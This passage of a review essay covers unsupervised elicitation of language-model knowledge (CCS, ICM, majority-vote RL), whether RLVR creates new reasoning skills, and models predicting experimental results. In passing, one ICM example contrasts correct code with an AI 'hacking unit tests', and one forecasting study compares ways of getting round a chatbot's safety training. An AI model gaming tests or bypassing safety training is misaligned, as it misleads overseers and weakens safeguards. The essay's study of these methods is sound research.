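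In another test, the prompt included wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy did not fall. Correctly answered questions in the prompt had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers. The result therefore may not show that the model represented the truth without outputting it.

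### Truth is not the only consistent thing

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it gave $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to every question containing the letter z, and the reverse to every other question. The proof doesn't show that a real probe would learn such a property, so they also ran experiments to see what probes do learn.

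Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other label-free methods then did no better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones, and often sorted the prompts by the random word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompts stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the methods predicted her opinion. In a third experiment, the probes could not predict Alice's answer just by detecting whether two words in the prompt matched, because she gave no opinion on the test question. The prompt showed only that she always answered wrongly about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answers.

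Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be consistent too. When people get a question wrong, the common human answer belongs to one of these sets of beliefs, and it may well be more prominent in the network than the truth.

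### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels instead of a direction inside the network. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that a base model can predict from one another. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

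Here $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts the contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

For example, the claims to be labelled might be "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. If exactly one claim in each opposing pair is true, there are four ways to label them. A model that has learned how people use the word "harmless" can use the first claim to help predict the second, so the set of labels that marks both as true scores highest.

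Trying every possible set would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Choose another example, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Show the model the other labelled examples and take the label it finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
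5. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, accept it only occasionally, and less often for larger drops and later in the search.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt.

| Task | ICM labels | Labels from people or answer keys | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
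| Judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Say which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

Models clearly beat people only on the blog task. Five annotators averaged about 60% on 100 test pairs, and labels from people were little use for training. The model had apparently learned patterns in writing that the annotators couldn't detect. But the answers were known, because the bloggers had stated their own gender. A specialist in writing style might also do better than the annotators.

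ICM's labels also worked better than labels with the same number of random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, its wrong labels may fit that understanding too, and training on them would reinforce the model's misunderstandings instead of averaging them out.

The researchers also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored it about the same overall as an assistant trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. When the researchers tested the assistants' reward models directly, the one trained on human labels did better on average. It reached 66% on two difficult collections, while most of the others scored close to chance.

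Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because it can find only concepts that are already prominent ("salient") in the model. The sun rule is arbitrary, but an unfamiliar scientific idea could be just as hard to find if a popular wrong idea is more prominent.

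*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why coherent labels might be correct. It treats coherence as a preference for whatever is simplest to describe given the pretrained model, and argues that this model is the best available guide because it has learned from the largest sample of data. On this account, the process as a whole is partly supervised, because the pretraining data guides it. But a misconception that fits well with everything else people write would also be coherent, so coherent labels could still be wrong.

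### Easy tests and harder ones

Much simpler methods do almost as well as ICM on some of these tasks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took a model's first answers, corrected the contradictions and fine-tuned the model on the result. This almost matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca. They also tried bootstrapping, which repeatedly uses a model's answers as the examples in its next prompt.

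They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. With the published code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, finding the best point to stop would have required the correct answers.

The 90.9% result on TruthfulQA may also be too high, because some correct answers may have leaked to the model through the consistency rule. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule on that task required two answers to receive the same label if the answer key marked both true or both false. If three contradictory answers to a question are all false, the rule implies that they are either all true or all false. They contradict one another, so they must all be false.

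*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used harder tests to evaluate bootstrapping, CCS and several related methods, but not ICM. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to an arithmetic problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, probably because punctuation is less prominent to the model. On statements from a political fact-checking website, nearly all the methods gave answers that followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

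The researchers also mixed arithmetic problems with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and uncertain about the politics, but the methods were often about equally confident about both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Each round made the next one more uniform, and nothing in the process could show that the political claims had no agreed answer.

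### Rewarding the most common answer

ICM judges answers that already exist. To train a model to produce answers, researchers can use reinforcement learning with rewards based on the model's own answers instead of an answer key. In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), a model answers each question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and every sample that matches it receives a reward. A low sampling temperature also favours the most common answer, but TTRL changes the weights, so what the model learns from one question can affect its answers to others.

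In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared TTRL with other methods on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. They trained the model on past AIME mathematics competition problems and tested it on four sets of problems, including the 2025 AIME.

| Basis of the reward | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 42.9% | 71.1% |
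| Lower uncertainty about the answer (EMPO) | 44.6% | 71.5% |
| Shape of the reasoning (SARL) | 45.8% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers | 46.7% | 71.7% |

The methods without labels did about as well as the one with labels, and the differences between the methods are too small to rank them. EMPO uses the model's confidence. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) explains that using confidence can work because pretrained models are fairly well calibrated, meaning they tend to be right more often when more confident.

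SARL's reward ignores the answer altogether. The method sorts the steps of a chain of thought into types, draws a link between two types whenever one directly follows the other, and calculates

$$\text{reward} = \frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

$C$ measures how often two types linked to the same third type are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two types. If planning, calculating and checking are all linked to one another, $C$ and $L$ are both 1 and the reward is 1. If calculating is linked to the other two but they aren't linked to each other, $C$ is 0, $L$ is 4/3 and the reward is about 0.43. A response with a wrong answer can still earn the full reward. Training with this reward worked about as well as training with correct answers, so the model could probably solve many of the problems already and needed only to do so more reliably.

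Majority voting has a more direct connection to the answer, but it can make a shared error worse. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer to a question 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. The wrong answer wins the vote. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of the winning answer relative to all the others:

| Rounds of training | Common wrong answer | Right answer |
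|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |

Ten attempts would include the right answer about 97% of the time before training, but only about 20% after five rounds.

The average score can rise while this happens. Suppose the figures are reversed on 70% of the questions, so that the right answer starts at 40% and wins the vote. Overall accuracy would then rise from 37% to about 68%, even though the model had almost stopped giving the right answer to the other 30% of questions. In real training, questions also influence one another, so improvement on some could correct the majority answer on others. But on an open problem with a popular wrong solution, the first vote would probably favour that solution.

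### Rewards at random

Wen and colleagues mention a finding that training with random rewards improved the benchmark scores of Qwen models but not those of Llama models. They attribute this to test material in the Qwen models' pretraining data.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't teach a model how to solve a problem. They might still change how it responds, for instance by making it more likely to use a method it already knows or recall an answer it has seen. An improvement after training is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards. This affects the comparison above, because Wang and colleagues used a Qwen model and their main results don't include a run with random rewards. Most of the ICM experiments used Llama models, to which the finding about random rewards doesn't apply.

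Random labels in a prompt can have a similar effect, even on Llama models. Shrivastava and colleagues found that four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, compared with no examples. On Alpaca, one example with a random label worked almost as well as several with correct labels. The examples presumably showed the model what kind of answer to give.

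With over ten times as many training examples for GSM8K and Alpaca, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing from the extra examples, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale. Their result suggests that a model's own labels can quickly bring out what it already knows, but that correct labels can continue to improve accuracy after that.

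### Problems that a model sets itself

TTRL and ICM still need people to supply the questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* has a model write its own. R-Zero, also from 2025, trains one copy of a model to set mathematics problems and another to solve them. The first copy gets the highest reward when the second one's answers are split about evenly, which keeps the problems from becoming too easy or impossible. The second copy then trains on the majority answer. But a majority answer is less reliable when the vote is split, so R-Zero favours the problems whose labels are most likely to be wrong.

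In Absolute Zero, also from 2025, the model writes short programs and uses them to set itself problems. A computer runs the code to check the solutions, so the answers come from outside the model.

| Method | Where the questions come from | What decides which answers to favour |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | People | Consistency between "Yes" and "No" |
| ICM | People | The model's predictions and consistency rules written by people |
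| TTRL | People | The model's majority answer |
| R-Zero | The model | The model's majority answer |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Running the code |

Only Absolute Zero has an outside check on whether an answer is right. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles the sum of a list of numbers, then has to predict the output for 3, 5 and 8. The computer runs the program and returns 32. If the model answers 31 on every attempt, a majority vote would reward every attempt, but Absolute Zero would reward none. Running the code can correct an error the model always makes, but only on questions a program can settle.

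## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Absolute Zero rewards a model only when running the code confirms its answer. Most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies a similar outside check to questions people supply. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, so it could find a method no person has used. Researchers disagree about whether this happens or whether the training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

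### One round of training

Most of the experiments on this question use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A formula turns each reward into an "advantage", which compares the answer with the rest of its group: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
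4. Training changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights.

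In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a question is useful for training, which requires a group of answers that includes both right and wrong ones. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers includes both with probability $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. For groups of eight, that is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, about 8% when $p$ is 0.01, and 0.008% when $p$ is one in 100,000.

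The model therefore learns nothing directly from a question it never gets right. Training on other questions could still help it answer that one, and much of the disagreement is about how far that help extends.

### Solving a problem at least once

A model's average score shows what it usually does, so researchers use pass@k to find out what it can do at all. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

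Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.01. After RLVR, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Problems the base model solves, on average | Problems the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 16 | 15 | 60 |
| 64 | 47 | 60 |
| 256 | 92 | 60 |

Training has made 60 problems easy for the model but left it unable to solve 40 others. The trained model therefore does far better than the base model with one attempt, but the base model solves more problems with 92 or more.

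### The evidence that training only sharpens

Real models show the same crossing. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the share solved at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher for the largest base model than for its trained version.

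Longer training widened the gap. These are the results for a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 821 competition problems that it had not practised:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The researchers also tried five other algorithms, and three of them raised pass@256 on these problems slightly above the base model's, to as much as 69.7%. Their results are therefore better evidence that RLVR does little to expand the range of problems a model can solve than that it always shrinks that range.

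Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On the two problems the researchers examined further, the base model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical answers. Two problems are a small sample, though, and in programming the trained model solved at least one problem that its starting model had missed.

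Distillation gave a different result. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can give a model new patterns of reasoning, whereas current RLVR can't. But DeepSeek-R1 is itself a product of large-scale RLVR, which leaves open whether RLVR created those patterns in the teacher or brought out existing ones. For questions that no person or model can answer, there may be no stronger teacher to learn from.

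### Learning to combine known skills

The same Qwen base model solved 96% of a popular set of 500 mathematics problems when given 256 attempts at each. That left very few problems on which reinforcement learning could show a new ability. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a task that could not have appeared in the base model's training data.

Researchers wrote 25 small functions that change a piece of text and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the text, so together they turn "hello" into "helo" and then "oleh". The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to learn each function separately. They then hid the definitions and trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row. They tested it on functions that had not appeared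 in the reinforcement learning problems.

After reinforcement learning on problems with only two functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Training on single functions left both scores near zero. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, also left them near zero. Even when rejection fine-tuning used the same two-function problems, the model never scored above 2.6% on problems with three.

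On the easy problems, the trained model's lead over the base model shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made the base model's occasional successes more frequent, the base model should have caught up when given more attempts.

The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on pairs of text functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. But a model that had never learned the basics of Countdown still failed completely after this training, which had taught it to combine skills but not the basic skills themselves.

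These results may explain why Sun and colleagues saw so little transfer when their model practised two mathematical skills separately. Nothing in its training rewarded combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models improved at chains of three to five calculations only if they had already seen worked examples with two. Reinforcement learning extended their ability to combine calculations but did not create it. Yuan and colleagues' model must also have solved some two-function problems before the training, or there would have been no correct answers to reward, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

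Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their text functions are much tidier than real reasoning. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested a similar idea on ordinary mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on joined pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

### A small improvement at every step

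A model might also solve new problems without learning new ways to combine skills. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. If training raises each step to 70%, this rises to 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, about 70 times as high. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RLVR produces new abilities this way, by making the model more reliable at each step so that the whole problem goes from practically impossible to solvable.

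The researchers tested the idea with four invented systems of calculation, one of which combined the positions of three lettered wheels. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations, then gave them problems with two to five. After training, the success rate was at least one in eight on 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The average rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. However, the Llama and Gemma models became noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered.

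Their own example shows how much the result depends on the number of attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts would get at least one correct answer in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. The base model could already solve the problem by Yue and colleagues' standard.

It is also unclear why practice on single operations was enough here but not for Yuan and colleagues. *h1* (2025), which chained school arithmetic problems together, also found that better accuracy on single problems may not carry over to long chains. Perhaps Wang and colleagues' models could already work through a long expression one operation at a time. Yuan and colleagues' model often skipped one of the two functions before it practised on pairs, and accuracy on single steps can't make up for a skipped step.

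### Longer training and new shortcuts

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that such training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. It is hard to tell where such an ability came from in ordinary language models, because nobody knows everything in their pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer from scratch on a made-up system of rules.

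Each rule replaces a string of letters with a single letter. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for ending on the right letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. The trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

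It did so by learning new shortcuts. For example, it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a" instead of going through "bc", although this direct step never appeared in pretraining. These shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the original rules only after about 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have missed them.

Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Suppose 4 of 16 answers end on the right letter, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of those 4 and in 6 of the 12 failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the one with the invalid shortcut. GRPO also uses the failures, and it makes the shortcut less probable because the shortcut appears in 50% of failures but only 25% of successes.

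The shortcuts were new, but only the token limit kept the base model from solving the problems. With more tokens, it might have solved them one rule at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits.

### Problems with no correct answer to reward

Cai and colleagues tried to help models with problems on which RLVR gets no signal. They let a model attempt each training problem 256 times and selected a few that it had solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to these, between 20 and 43 in each round. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions, trained it further with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process twice.

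They did this with five models and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 problems that the base models had solved.

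This is good evidence that a model can exceed its base model's limit, but much of the gain may come from the teacher's solutions. The comparison included no model that had only been fine-tuned on them. Like distillation, the method needs a teacher who can solve the problems.

The effect of plain RLVR varies widely around the average. It raised pass@256 from 12% to 37% for one Qwen model on the 2025 AIME, and lowered it from 74% to 55% for a Llama model on an easier test. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found both gains and losses within a single run. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. A drop in pass@k therefore doesn't rule out real gains.

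### When does an ability count as present?

Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success, although pass@k counts them as solutions. A model can reason badly and still write the right number, and this becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked by hand the school arithmetic problems that the models had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of thought. On the AIME, it had at least one sound chain of thought for five out of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

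The limited number of attempts is a bigger problem. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model failed certain picture mazes in up to 512 attempts, and infers that no number of attempts would have produced a valid solution. But 512 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 0.6%. Chance can also make a problem seem to change from unsolvable to solvable, or the reverse, without any training in between. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average will look unsolvable in about 60% of tests with 256 attempts and solvable in the rest.

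More attempts would not settle the matter, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. As Yue and colleagues concede, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. "The base model can already do it" therefore means little unless we specify how many attempts the model needs. The claim is informative if the model needs a few hundred, which anyone could make. But a model that needs many millions hardly has the ability in any useful sense, so training that makes the answer common has added something.

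How many answers it is practical to sample depends on whether they can be checked. For an open problem whose solutions can be run through a proof checker, a success rate of one in a million may be enough, because someone could check a million answers and keep the one that passes. When a question has no accepted check, a correct answer among a million wrong ones is useless because nobody can pick it out.

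The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues count a new combination of old skills, while Yue and colleagues ask whether the base model could ever have written the same reasoning. On either definition, the experiments with artificial tasks show that reinforcement learning can make a model reliably produce combinations and shortcuts that the base model almost never produced. None of them shows a model gaining, from rewards alone, a basic skill it had no starting point for. The experiments also used fairly small models, so they don't show how far the much larger training runs behind today's leading models can go.

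### What a game supplies

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used reinforcement learning to become far stronger at the board game Go than the best human players. It learned by playing against itself, without any records of human games. Yuan and colleagues cite its successor, AlphaZero, as the most famous case of a program that learned its strategies from scratch.

Yue and colleagues point to two differences between such programs and language models. First, games have far fewer possible moves. A Go board has 361 points, so there are at most about 6 × 10¹² ways to play five moves, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ ways to write five tokens. Second, a language model can't start from scratch, because random text almost never contains a correct proof. It needs pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding, but pretraining also steers it towards familiar kinds of reasoning. Most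 attempts at unfamiliar reasoning are nonsense and get no reward, so reinforcement learning tends to push the model back towards what it already knew.

In Go, by contrast, even two players who move at random will produce a winner. A program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games at every level of skill, because its opponent improves along with it. By Cai and colleagues' formula, this is the success rate at which a group of attempts is most likely to contain both successes and failures. The games therefore never become too easy or too hard to learn from. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before each move and learned to prefer the moves that the search favoured, which gave it guidance throughout the game as well as at the end.

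The rules of Go determine who has won, even if the winning moves look strange to people. An answer key only covers questions that somebody has already answered. A proof checker can verify a proof of a new theorem if someone has stated the theorem precisely, but the theorem's difficulty is fixed, so the model may fail at every attempt. The model can practise on easier theorems, though nobody knows beforehand which of them will help it prove the hard one. An experiment can test a prediction about the world, but it may take months, while a computer can play a game of Go in minutes or less.

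## Can language models predict results that nobody yet knows?

Testing a prediction by experiment may take months. Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then checking its predictions against later results that are already published but unknown to the model. Bekhuis suggested this test for older discovery software. It is fair only if the training text contains nothing from after the date.

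### Materials that nobody had tested

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, applied the test to thermoelectrics, materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. They trained Word2vec, a much simpler program than a language model, on 3.3 million scientific abstracts. Word2vec learns to predict the words near a given word, and represents each word as a list of 200 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

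The program treats a chemical formula as a word, so it can measure how close any compound is to the word "thermoelectric", even if no abstract mentions both. For example, the compound CsAgGa₂Se₄ tended to appear near "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are also associated with thermoelectrics. When a compound ranks close to "thermoelectric" but nobody has studied it as one, the evidence for the prediction is scattered across different abstracts.

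The researchers made 18 collections of abstracts, each ending before a different year from 2001 to 2018, and trained the program separately on each. They then listed the 50 unstudied compounds closest to the word "thermoelectric". Over the next five years, a listed compound was eight times as likely as a random one to be studied as a thermoelectric. It was only three times as likely as a random compound with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is more demanding because a chemist would already know to look for a band gap.

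One of the top five compounds on the 2009 list, CuGaTe₂, appeared in a 2012 publication and turned out to be among the best thermoelectrics known. Other scientists suggested two more of the five about eight or nine years after the program could have listed them. Nobody had studied the last two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

However, the eightfold figure counts compounds that scientists studied, whether or not the compounds worked well. A program could score well by predicting what scientists will find interesting. Tshitoyan and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.52 between the program's ranking of 83 materials and laboratory values for the standard measure of thermoelectric quality. But the abstracts may already have described many of those materials as good.

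### Which abstract is true?

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a direct test of the ability to predict results. The test used 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the original.

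The models did not have to answer in words. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice. For a text of $t$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given each a probability of 0.25.

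The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The human average rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on each abstract were counted. Base models did better than versions trained to chat. Both models and people were right more often when they were more confident.

Luo and colleagues checked for leakage in several ways. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online as drafts. A standard test for memorised text detected the Gettysburg Address but found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that did not include the test items, and it also beat the experts.

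The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so clumsy editing can't explain most of their success. But researchers write an abstract's background after they know the result, and may emphasise whatever makes that result seem natural. BrainBench therefore shows that models are better than neuroscientists at matching a result to its published introduction, which is easier than predicting it from the plan of an experiment.

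Newer models did much worse on a harder test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a description. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got between 14% and 26% right, and experts got about 20%. Leaked answers in the training data would have raised the models' scores, so leakage can't explain why they were so low.

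The experts knew much better than the models which of their answers to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence. This may differ from the BrainBench result because Luo and colleagues inferred confidence from the difference in perplexity, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. The models may contain information about their own reliability that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

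### Predicting experiments on AI

Models can also learn to predict results from past outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and had models predict which would score higher on a set of tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with a program that searched for papers published before June 2024. On 1,585 pairs that included at least one idea from after that date, the system was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right about 52% of the time, and other leading models of the time did about as badly.

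The researchers also recruited 25 experts and gave them 45 of the more difficult pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The majority of the experts chose correctly on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the system. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 27 pairs, but the researchers picked these experts using the same 45 pairs, which inflated their score. With so few pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by 7 percentage points. The system's ability to predict is well established, but this comparison is too small to establish that it predicts better than the best experts.

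Ideas from published papers might have left traces online before the papers came out. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 35 ideas from unpublished projects, and it was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system more likely to pick them.

By October 2026, leading models could make useful predictions without this special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Some changes were meant to improve performance and others to worsen it. The researchers ran the experiments and compared the results with five models' predictions. The table shows how often each model predicted the right direction of change, how much variation its predictions shared with the results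 (R²), and how large its predicted changes were relative to the real ones (the slope, ideally 1).

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

An R² of 0.49 would be useful for choosing which experiments to run. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that a predictor ranks highest has, on average, √R² times the best idea's advantage over a typical one. For Opus 5.5, that is 70%. The tasks came from old public competitions, so the models may have read about which methods worked. Bansal and colleagues also did not compare the models with people.

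Extra knowledge or training also seems to help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that models ranked new experiments better when given knowledge gained from past experiments in the same setting. This can help more than switching models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general models, as Wen and colleagues' result would suggest.

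### Predicting experiments on people

In social science, a model can simulate the participants. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 each message that the real participants had read, and had it answer the questions as various Americans would. The predicted effect was the difference between its average answers after different messages.

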